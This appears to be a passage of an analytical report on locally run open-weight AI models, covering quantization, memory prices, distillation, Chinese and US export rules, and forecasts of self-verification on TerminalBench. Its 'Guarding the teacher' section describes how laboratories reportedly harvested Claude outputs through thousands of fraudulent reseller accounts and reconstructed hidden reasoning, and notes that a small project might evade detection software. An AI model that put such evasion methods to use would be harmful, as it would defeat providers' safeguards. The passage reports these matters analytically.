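Sparse attention reduces the time spent reading the cache. For each new token, a layer selects the most relevant earlier tokens and reads only those. If it selects 2,000 tokens out of 100,000, it reads a fiftieth of the cache, plus whatever it needs to make the selection. The cache still takes up the same space, because a token that is irrelevant now may matter later. Linear attention saves both space and time but keeps less detail.

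Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on 4 December 2026, also reduces the memory needed for weights. It has about 35 billion main parameters, 3.8 billion of them active, and another 20.5 billion in a lookup table, according to Faisal's *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (2026). The table, called Engram, stores information about short sequences of tokens. The model needs only a few rows at a time, so the table can stay on the solid-state drive while the main parameters occupy faster memory.

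Qwen's download page lists 57 billion total parameters, well above the 40 billion that is usually a reasonable limit for a local model. But if the table is kept on the drive, a 3-bit version needs only about 18 GB of memory. Unsloth recommends starting with a small 4-bit version on a 24 GB device, or a 3-bit version with a short context on an 18 GB device.

The model accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens, but few home computers have enough memory for that many. If its cache grows as fast as that of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a full context would take up 21.5 GB, more than the 3-bit weights. A 32 GB card running a 20.5 GB version of the model would have room for roughly half a million tokens, which is still plenty for an agent to keep the original instructions, the program and all its test results in context.

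Time may be a tighter limit than memory. Qwen suggests allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning in agent tasks, which would take almost two and a half hours at 30 tokens a second. Users can choose a lower reasoning effort, but Unsloth warns that in long agent tasks this can lead to more failures and retries and so may not save time. Likewise, skipping a self-check saves a minute but may add an hour if the work was wrong.

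### What an agent loses with fewer bits

Quantization saves time as well as memory. At 3 bits, the dense 27B model reads about 10 GB per token instead of 13.5. Quantization also alters the model's predictions slightly, and these changes can add up over a long task.

In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025), Dong, Tang and colleagues compared 15 compressed models on 12 agent tasks. Storing each weight in 4 bits lowered scores by 1% to 3% when the models planned workflows or called tools, but accuracy fell by 10% to 15% on realistic applications, which combine such skills.

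Errors accumulating over many tool calls could explain much of this difference. After student-conditioned training, Qwen3.5-27B made about 39 tool calls per task. If every call had to succeed and quantization lowered each call's chance of success from 99.5% to 99%, the chance of completing all 39 would drop from 82% to 68%. The loss should be smaller for an agent that can notice a failed call and recover from it.

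Quantization can also reduce accuracy on long texts. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five models on inputs of more than 64,000 tokens and on tasks with long outputs. With 8-bit weights, accuracy fell by about 0.8% on average. With 4-bit weights, it fell by as much as 59% on some long-input tasks. The loss depended heavily on the model and the quantization method. On one task, the same 4-bit method lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 32% but left Qwen2.5 72B almost unaffected.

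The evidence on whether quantization causes looping is mixed. Ellis, the software company owner who runs Qwen models locally, found that endless loops were most common in heavily quantized versions. But *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that quantized reasoning models did not write longer answers, and that 4-bit weights could preserve almost all of their accuracy. It also found significant risks at lower precision, especially for smaller models and harder problems.

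These findings are compatible because average answer lengths on self-contained problems can hide a few endless loops, and an agent has more opportunities to get stuck over dozens of turns. Excess text also has causes other than quantization. Sagrista Selles says the 35B model "tends to overthink a lot", although the 26.6 GB file on that laptop stores about 6 bits per parameter.

The three studies from 2025 used older models that lack Qwen's newer combination of linear and full attention, so their percentages may not apply to the local models of late 2026. For now, 4 bits looks like a reasonable compromise for short coding tasks. A user who gives an agent long documents or many steps has more reason to use 6 or 8 bits, despite the extra memory required.

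### Buying memory during a shortage

That memory has become much more expensive because AI data centres are buying so much of it. The market research firm IDC says AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the available capacity for DRAM, the chips used as working memory, and for NAND, the chips in solid-state drives. IDC forecasts that PC prices will rise 15.7% in 2027 and shipments will fall to 227 million, the lowest annual total since 2005 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

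IDC expects supply to remain tight throughout 2027 because manufacturers will probably direct new capacity to AI and servers first. It expects relief only in the second half of 2028, and some industry sources think the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030. The drive that holds Qwen4's lookup table uses NAND, so moving data from working memory to the drive doesn't completely avoid the shortage.

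Graphics card prices have risen even faster than PC prices. In late October, the cards cost 35% more than three months earlier, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 in 2025. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the cheapest US listings had passed $5,000 and buyers were putting the cards into AI servers in bulk. On 15 November, prices at the retailer Newegg started at $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*.

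Apple's computers are now a serious alternative. Stout reports in *Mac Studio M5 Max, M5 Ultra* that the cheapest Mac Studio costs $2,499, 25% more than before. The M5 Ultra version starts at $5,499 with 96 GB of memory. The complete computer costs less than an RTX 5090 alone and has three times as much memory, but only about two-thirds of the bandwidth. The upgrade to 256 GB costs $4,000, or $25 per additional gigabyte.

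The M5 Ultra is also available with up to 512 GB of memory, enough for some models that are far too large for a graphics card. At 4 bits, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would occupy 377 GB and read 20 GB per token, which would limit it to 60 tokens a second. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, repaired 76% of the errors it detected, compared with 55% for the best of the small Qwen models. People who can afford that much memory can therefore run models that are much better at repairing errors, without waiting for small models to improve.

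Most people can't, and the shortage pushes them toward smaller models, which tend to be worse at repairing the errors they find. The budget laptops in IDC's forecast have 16 GB of memory, too little for even the smallest 3-bit version of Qwen4-35B-A3B. Qwen3.5-9B would fit easily at 4 bits, but it repaired only 24% of its detected errors.

Renting the same model online is also cheap. Sagrista Selles lists a hosted Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at $0.15 per million input tokens and $1 per million generated tokens. With the token counts that Luo and colleagues measured for the earlier model of that size, a solved task would cost about 9 cents before student-conditioned training and 12 cents after. At the higher figure, a $6,599 card would pay for itself after about 54,000 solved tasks, ignoring electricity and the rest of the computer. Generating that many tokens at 100 a second would take about 300 days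 without a break.

The calculation is different for someone who already owns the hardware or would otherwise pay for a frontier model. Ellis's workstation card, for example, paid for itself within two or three months. But a person buying a card today to run a small model would need a reason other than saving money, such as keeping private code at home or working offline. An owner who leaves the agent running overnight can also tolerate slow checks, because an extra hour costs little more than the electricity.

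## Who can supply such models, and who may stop them

Most of the local models discussed so far come from Alibaba, Google and Meta. To supply one, a developer needs computing power, usually a stronger model to learn from, and a reason to publish the result. Chip shortages and limits on access to closed models mainly hold back large open-weight models. Small models need fewer chips and less access to closed models, so their supply depends more on whether developers want to publish them and whether governments allow it.

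### Ten times the computing power

Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. Both Chinese companies publish weights, and Zhipu AI, now better known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. A laboratory with a tenth of the computing power can keep up only by using it more efficiently than its rivals, because methods that help every laboratory equally do not narrow the gap.

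Epoch AI thinks the rich laboratories are more likely to find new methods first, because they have more computing power and pay better. Researchers need computing power to test whether an idea works on large models, and laboratories spend most of their computing budget on such experiments. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Talent could in principle outweigh these advantages. DeepSeek, for instance, invented GRPO, which laboratories everywhere now use for reinforcement learning.

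Copying an idea is easier than finding it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. But a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, and its rivals would keep improving meanwhile. Rich laboratories can also copy ideas from others, and published weights are especially easy to study.

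Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising way to catch up, because it helps lagging laboratories much more than leading ones. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the computing power needed several-fold. A threefold saving would reduce a tenfold gap in computing power to an effective gap of about 3.3-fold, and a sixfold saving would reduce it to about 1.7-fold. On this estimate, poorer laboratories can get close to the frontier but probably can't overtake it.

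All this concerns laboratories that want to match the frontier, and a local model is a much smaller project. Training a language model takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. With 30 trillion tokens, a dense 27-billion-parameter model would need about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighth of the guess for o1, which dates from 2024. A mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters would need about 5 × 10²³. Experiments come on top of this and can cost more than the final run, but many companies could still afford it. The compute gap affects local models mostly through their teachers, which are large.

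American export rules may widen the gap. On 15 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not legally import, a loophole McQue (2026) describes in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. Data centres now need a licence to provide companies headquartered in China with "significant" computing power from such chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, too recently to have affected any model that people can download today.

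Chinese laboratories have had time to adapt to the chip shortage. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations at a Shanghai AI conference, calls it "a managed condition rather than a crisis". One burden is the time engineers spend adapting models to Chinese chips. If chips become scarcer still, a company could save them by training fewer large models and more small ones, but the small models would then have weaker large models to learn from.

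### Guarding the teacher

Closed laboratories try to prevent competitors from training on their models' output. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The table adds a rough token count, using Nathan Lambert's assumption of 10,000 tokens per exchange. Lambert builds open models at the research institute Ai2 and writes the newsletter Interconnects.

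| Laboratory | Exchanges | Tokens (rough) | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Coding agents, tool use |

DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil its own R1 into smaller models, so MiniMax's share would have been ample for training and DeepSeek's modest. Anthropic identified the laboratories from technical traces such as network addresses and account data, which outsiders can't check. It also competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips, so it has an interest in concluding that their progress depends on American models.

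Banning accounts has had limited success. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the laboratories went through resellers who spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic has since tightened identity checks, built software that looks for suspicious patterns, and begun sharing what it finds with other laboratories. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

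Laboratories can also hide a model's reasoning. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full chain of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Competitors have tried to get around this. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

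An agent's checks are harder to hide than its reasoning. If an agent works on a customer's computer, that computer has to run the agent's commands, so the customer can record every test and repair. The agent's reasons for choosing a test may stay hidden, but a student model could still learn a good deal from the tests themselves.

Teaching a model to check its work also wouldn't take many exchanges. Luo and colleagues started from 11,806 tasks when they taught small Qwen models to do this. If the teacher took ten turns per task, that would be about 118,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the number Anthropic attributes to MiniMax. Software that looks for very large numbers of similar requests might miss a project of that size.

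Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 can also serve as teachers for local models. On-policy distillation practically requires an open-weight teacher, because it uses the teacher's token probabilities, which a service that returns only text doesn't supply. Better protection of closed models would therefore slow the development of local models mainly by slowing the development of the large open-weight models used to train them.

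### No agreed figure for distillation

Nobody has measured how far behind open-weight models would be without distillation from closed ones. Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted, but gives no number. Epoch AI bases its several-fold estimate on a few loosely comparable cases. One is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of how Ai2 trained it, so distillation could account for much less than the full sixfold difference in tokens.

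Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time, arguing in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that models now learn more from their own attempts at tasks than from a teacher's answers. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert adds that new limits on distillation would not determine how open and closed models compare. The two estimates partly concern different questions, because a method can save a lot of computing power in one stage of training without determining who is ahead at the end.

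For local models, the size of the student sets another limit. Epoch AI lists the scores of DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, and of Qwen2.5 models trained on its output:

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
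| 1.5B student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, a set of competition problems easier than the AIME, even the 7B student comes within five points of its teacher. On the science questions of GPQA, it falls 22 points short, and the 1.5B student scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When a test has become easy for the teacher, distillation appears to lose almost nothing. The 32B student, about the largest that fits on a gaming card, does well on all three tests, but they measure single answers, not long tasks in which a model checks and repairs its work.

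### Why companies give weights away

A company that publishes a model gives up some of the revenue it could earn by selling access, since others may then host the model more cheaply. Companies still publish models for several reasons. Outside researchers study and improve models they can download, and Lambert notes that Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the default for such work. Benchmark scores near the frontier attract customers and investors, which matters most to young companies with little revenue. Some buyers will only use a model they can run themselves.

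Companies often change their minds about whether to release open models. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, though it promised open versions eventually. Meta published Muse Glimmer four months later. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded. Epoch AI, which recounts both cases up to April, doubts that anyone can predict how many future models will be open.

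A company takes less commercial risk by publishing small models than large ones, because small models compete less with what it sells. Since mid-2024, Alibaba has released most of its models but kept the best ones closed, and Epoch AI saw signs in early 2026 that the company was becoming more restrictive. Google sells access to its Gemini models and publishes the smaller Gemma models, and Lambert describes Gemma 4 in Interconnects as "a wild success". If companies become more cautious about publishing, we expect them to withhold their largest models first.

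Amazon and Mistral recently released large open-weight models for different reasons. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Amazon rents out servers, so it can earn money from customers who run the free model on them. Paris-based Mistral released the trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported. A European developer can appeal to governments that don't want to depend on American or Chinese companies, and Lambert thinks open models are the only way for most countries to get started with AI of their own. At 4 bits per parameter, Large 4 would fill about 500 GB, so it is too large to run locally, but it could serve as a teacher for smaller models that do.

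The most serious commercial threat to open-weight models may be a lack of feedback. Anthropic and OpenAI can see how their coding agents perform on customers' real work and may be able to train on the results. In Interconnects, Lambert calls this the first technical area in which closed laboratories can clearly pull ahead. The developer of a model that runs on someone's home computer normally doesn't see how it performs. Records of checks that missed an error in real work would be excellent material for teaching self-verification, but developers can't collect the ones that local models produce.

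If Alibaba stopped publishing models, the existing Qwen models would still work, and others could keep training them cheaply, as Luo and colleagues did. But all five local models they tested came from Alibaba, which shows how much depends on one company. Without new base models, further training would eventually bring smaller gains.

### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government could affect the supply of local models more than any other government, because so many of the good ones are Chinese. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The additions cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The main targets are top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES (2026). Until the final list takes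 effect, companies must register before they export any of the 23 technologies.

The draft treats open-weight models favourably. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so it would not restrict the published training methods for self-verification. The ministry promises automatic licences for new open-source releases of restricted technology. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, the Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026) quote the ministry as saying that such exports can essentially go ahead as soon as a company files the paperwork.

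The ministry also says that the controls on large models don't cover access through a website, an app or a programming interface, or "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would normally count as an export. The exemption for lightweight deployment could matter a great deal for local models, but the ministry doesn't say how small a model has to be to qualify, so it's unclear whether a 35-billion-parameter model on a gaming card would.

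The draft's stricter rules would ban exports of technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding security flaws. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry wants to prevent misuse that could threaten critical infrastructure. A general coding agent that tests and repairs its programs can also look for security flaws, so developers may find it hard to tell whether the rules cover their models.

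So far the process has not stopped releases. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reports that both companies had state approval within a week of the announcement. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) says that MiniMax's registration covers open-source releases and models the company has not yet published. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B a month later.

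Still, a government that issues licences automatically can stop doing so. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a speech that month, and concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. The October draft favours openness for most models but gives officials a list of who exports what. The ministry also promises to remove outdated technologies from its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). A restricted skill could therefore still reach local models after a delay.

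The United States might also restrict Chinese models. Trivium China, a research firm, said on a podcast in July that Washington was moving to limit their spread in America. But the November rule on remote access applies to chips and the data centres that use them, so it doesn't prevent an American from downloading Qwen.

### Should governments restrict released weights?

The main argument for restriction is that a developer can't take back a model it has published. If Anthropic discovers that a customer is using Claude to break into computers, it can close the account or change the model. Anyone can run downloaded weights outside the developer's own app, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains, so the developer can't see how people use them or correct a mistake. Users can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

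Self-verification strengthens this argument somewhat. An agent trying to break into a computer, like one working on the Coq proof, gets a clear answer about whether it succeeded, so it can test and revise its attempts with little human help. Getting better at fixing its mistakes would make it more dangerous as well as more useful. For instance, GLM-5.2 would probably need to fix more of its own failures to get further in AISI's simulated network attack.

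Opponents can reply that closed models aren't fully under control either. The account networks that Anthropic describes kept working after many bans, and an attacker could use the same resellers. Defenders also have access to stronger models than attackers can run locally, since the best local models are roughly half a year to a year behind the frontier. But an account ban at least delays an attacker and costs them money, and software that nobody has updated for years remains vulnerable however good the defenders' models are.

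Privacy and competition are the usual arguments against restriction. A clinic or a law firm can use a local model without sending its records to another company. Webster notes that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot compete with OpenAI and Anthropic by offering cheaper open models that customers can host and adapt themselves. In Interconnects, Lambert expects governments and other institutions to support open models so that one or a few companies don't control the most powerful AI. Supporters of restriction can answer that limiting only the most capable models would preserve most of these benefits, since a clinic that summarises records with a 27-billion-parameter model, for example, doesn't need the weights of a frontier model.

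Lambert thinks bans on open models would fail in practice. Training a strong model that is somewhat behind the frontier costs little compared with running one for millions of customers. Lambert argues that if the United States banned open models above some amount of training compute, another country would eventually train and publish one, and Americans would use it with less oversight than before.

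That is a good argument against expecting a permanent ban to work, but a weaker one against seeking a delay. Only a handful of companies publish strong models, most of them in two countries, and large businesses would avoid a model that was illegal to use. A year's delay could give people time to fix vulnerable software. But the United States and China would have to act together, and China's draft makes most open releases easier.

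A limit based on training compute would also mostly miss local models. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 27-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation would need about half that. Such a rule would affect the large open-weight teachers first, and small models could still learn from teachers that people had already downloaded.

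### Models that never leave the laboratory

Frontier companies may themselves decide to release less. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

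The longer companies hold models back, the more the measured lag understates the true lag, as it did with GPT-4. If companies stopped releasing stronger models and local models kept improving at their present rate, within about a year the best local models would match the best model anyone could buy. A comparison of public models would then show no gap, even though the companies' private models would have had another year of development.

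Local models might not keep improving at that rate, however, because the models they learn from could no longer learn from the strongest models. Epoch AI lists this among the limits of distillation, noting that laboratories could reserve their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. Keeping a model secret would also prevent other laboratories from learning that its approach works, as they learned from the release of o1 that reasoning models worked and were worth the effort.

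The companies could meanwhile use their private models to speed up their research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the benefit was perhaps noticeable and would probably grow within a few years, which could widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. By November, METR attributed most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI helping with research.

Developers of local models could still improve self-verification without a frontier teacher. Ornith's models practise on tasks they write themselves, and the small models in *S²R* learned to check their work from their own wrong answers. Both methods need a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which exists for much of software and mathematics. For research articles and other open-ended work, a student model depends more on a teacher with good judgement, and even the public frontier models fall short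 there.

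## Forecasts and how to test them

Between early 2027 and early 2028, a model that runs on one gaming card will probably reach the point of repairing 70% of the errors it detects. It will probably take longer, until between spring 2027 and early 2029, for 65% of the solutions that pass its own checks to be correct. These ranges come from a calculation that anyone can redo as new models appear. Most published forecasts are about general ability, not self-verification, and the one with the most exact date has already proved wrong.

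### The gap that was due to close on 3 December

Around June 2026, Dborin fitted a straight line to the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026). The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. On that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, using a related index from the same company. The different index makes this an inexact test, but a lag of zero would have required at least a tie, and the best closed model was 31 points ahead.

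Dborin was half joking and gave the main reason for doubt in the same post. Repeating the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks produced an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. On coding, the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other benchmarks it had grown moderately.

Using a straight line was also a problem, because a straight line would have the lag falling by the same number of days each month, even when few days are left. Open-weight developers learn partly from closed models that are already public, and they need time to train their own, so the last few months of the lag should be harder to remove than the first.

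Another set of figures shows how much the choice of curve matters. Citizen Hacker's *The Metric* tracks how long open-weight models take to reach successive scores on SWE-bench Verified, and this lag fell from 440 days to 106 in roughly two years. A straight line through those two values reaches zero less than eight months later. A curve through the same values that shrinks the lag by a constant proportion each year still gives 67 days at that point, and 26 days two years after the 106-day value.

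The slope of a fitted line also depends on which models came out last. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index, close to Raschka's 93 days. On these two measurements, the lag hardly changed during the half-year in which it was supposed to disappear.

Assuming no change can be just as misleading. In a 2024 question, a copy of which is hosted by Mantic, the researcher Nicholas Carlini asked how long the delay between closed and open models would be in 2027. He put the delay at two years and described it as fairly consistent since GPT-2. Projecting that figure forward would have predicted a far longer lag than the few months of 2026.

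Citizen Hacker's *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* makes a similar forecast, giving an 85% probability that downloadable models will match Claude Mythos Preview in reasoning, software engineering and computer security by 31 December 2026. Anthropic restricted that model to eleven partner organisations because it is good at finding security flaws. The forecast's preferred projection is based on only five or six data points.

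The security part looks doubtful. In October, Epoch AI still put the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on security tasks. Epoch also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. But an attacker who starts from a fix already knows where the flaw is, whereas Mythos Preview finds unknown flaws.

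Forecasts about a named model are easier to score than forecasts about "the frontier". According to Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, the forecasting site's question on whether an open-source model would reach GPT-4's capabilities before 2027 resolved as yes. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) had a target that moved every year. It resolved as no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled it for 2026.

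### When today's best models might run at home

The most specific forecast for home hardware is from *The Desktop Frontier*, an engineering conference talk by Osman (2026). Osman expects that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory, will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, and calls this forecast conservative.

The argument relies on the "densing law", which holds that the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and a 32 GB card can hold about 40 billion at 4 bits each. Fitting the same ability on the card would mean cutting the parameter count by a factor of 18.6, or 4.2 halvings, which would take about 15 months. Osman allows 18 months, about three more than this estimate.

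The law may not apply to agents, because the study behind it tested 51 base models on knowledge, mathematics and short programs. Alibaba's coding models shrank much faster than the law predicts. Within about two months, Qwen3.6-27B overtook a model nearly 15 times its size, though the larger model still did better on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Luo and colleagues included GLM-5.2 among the ten agents they tested, so their results give a fairly exact idea of what Osman's forecast would mean for self-verification. A local model at GLM-5.2's level would repair about 76% of the errors it detected, and about 63% of the solutions that passed its checks would be correct.

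The blogger solresol expects a longer wait. In a summer 2026 post about how abilities "cascade" down to cheaper hardware, solresol estimates that an ability takes 4 to 8 months to spread from frontier to open-weight models, and another 10 to 20 months to reach a gaming computer. Solresol also assumes that ordinary frontier models will match Mythos Preview by the end of 2026. Adding the two delays, 14 to 28 months in total, gives a home version in 2028 or 2029.

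These intervals are partly guesses, and solresol admits to a poor forecasting record, usually erring on the slow side. Benchmarks suggest that the intervals are too long. The post compares today's small models with GPT-4o, but by Epoch AI's figures, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model passed GPT-4o's score on the Intelligence Index six and a half months after GPT-4o's release. A small Gemma model passed GPT-4o in LM Arena's user votes after ten months.

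However, solresol expects a gaming computer to get the frontier's features first and its "dependability rather later". The local Qwen models already fit this pattern, since they check nearly everything but repair less.

In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder forecasts when an even cheaper machine, an ordinary MacBook Air, will run a model as good as Claude Fable 5. The forecast assumes that open-weight models stay about four months behind on benchmarks and that small models keep improving. It ignores future improvements in laptops, which Pateder considers conservative. The dates are for matching Fable 5's benchmark scores, and Pateder expects equal performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months.

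All three forecasts assume that companies will keep publishing better models. In May 2026, Nathan Lambert bet in Interconnects that Chinese open-weight labs would run into funding difficulties as early as the end of the year, and that their models would show the effects three to nine months later. If the difficulties began in December, slower progress would start to show between March and September 2027. Lambert also expects open-weight labs to keep pace on established benchmarks but not in every area, because closed models tend to be more robust than their scores suggest.

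### Four tests on one benchmark

Four thresholds on TerminalBench 2.1 would show directly whether local models had learned to check their work, which none of these forecasts would. Testers would need to use the Terminus-2 harness and replay each agent's first complete solution as Luo and colleagues did. The table gives their results for Qwen3.6-27B, the best local model they tested.

| Measure | Threshold | Qwen3.6-27B | Status |
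|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a check after the first complete solution | 95% | 99.6% | Met |
| Pass reliability | 65% | 54% | Not met |
| Repair rate | 70% | 55% | Not met |
| Final accuracy | Frontier's level a year earlier | 57% | Probably met |

The middle two thresholds correspond roughly to the best models of spring 2026. In the study, only Claude Opus 4.8 met both.

Even 65% is a modest standard, because about a third of the solutions that pass are still wrong. If a model's checks pass 90% of its correct solutions and catch 60% of the wrong ones, it would have to get 80% of tasks right at the first attempt to reach 90% pass reliability, and no agent in the study reached 50%.

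The benchmark version has to stay fixed. According to Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5 solved 83.8% of the tasks in version 2.1 but only 33.8% in version 3.0. The testing organisation Vals AI has moved to version 4.0 and no longer runs 2.1 on new models. The older tasks are still public, so others can keep using them.

The same tester should also run every model. For GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, the official leaderboard of Terminal-Bench (2026) lists 83.4%, but Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists 57.3%. For Qwen3.8-27B, a local model that Alibaba released in late summer 2026, Qwen reports 73.0% and Vals AI reports 58.4%. These differences are larger than the usual improvement from one model generation to the next.

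The model must also fit in the machine's memory. At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3.8-27B needs at least 20 GB of memory with a context of 100,000 tokens. A 24 GB card should be just enough, and a 32 GB card would leave more room. Testers should run this 4-bit version, since results for the full model might not hold for the one people use at home.

Three runs of 89 tasks are too few to settle a close result. In the study, Qwen3.6-27B had roughly 95 detected errors and 120 solutions that passed its checks, so each rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Ten runs would reduce it to about five.

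### A worked forecast

Predicting when a local model will cross the two unmet thresholds takes a starting point and a rate of progress. Nobody has measured the repair rate or pass reliability of Qwen3.8-27B, but both usually rise with final accuracy. Straight lines fitted to the ten agents in the study give

repair rate ≈ 1.10 × final accuracy − 14

pass reliability ≈ 0.57 × final accuracy + 19

with every rate in percent. A repair rate of 70% therefore corresponds to a final accuracy of about 76%, and a pass reliability of 65% to about 81%. The second figure is less certain, because it lies slightly above the final accuracy of all ten agents.

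Qwen3.8-27B would probably score about 68% under the conditions Luo and colleagues used. It scored 9.6 points higher than Qwen3.6-27B in Qwen's own tests, which suggests 67%. Vals AI put it 9.4 points behind GLM-5.2, which suggests 69%. It is reassuring that these estimates agree even though the two testers' raw scores for the model are far apart.

For the rate of progress, it is better to count failed tasks than points, since a model near 100% has few points left to gain. Qwen3.5-27B failed 53.6% of the tasks and Qwen3.6-27B failed 43.1%, so one generation removed about a fifth of the failures. If Qwen3.8-27B is at 68%, it removed about a quarter. After n more generations, the share of failed tasks would be

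f = f₀ × (1 − v) × (1 − s)ⁿ

where f₀ is today's 32%, s is the share of failures that each generation removes, and v is the share removed by extra training in verification.

The base case assumes that s is 20%, v is zero, and a new generation arrives every four months. Failures fall from 32% to 25.6%, then 20.5%, then 16.4%. They must fall below 24% to meet the repair threshold, which takes two generations, and below 19% to meet the pass-reliability threshold, which takes three. The table changes one assumption at a time.

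| Assumption | Repair rate of 70% | Pass reliability of 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | Spring 2027 | Late summer 2027 |
| Verification training removes 31% of failures | Possible now | Around the start of 2027 |
| A generation removes 12% of failures, not 20% | Late summer 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Six months between generations, not four | Late summer 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Qwen3.8-27B starts at 58%, not 68% | Late summer 2027 | Around the end of 2027 |

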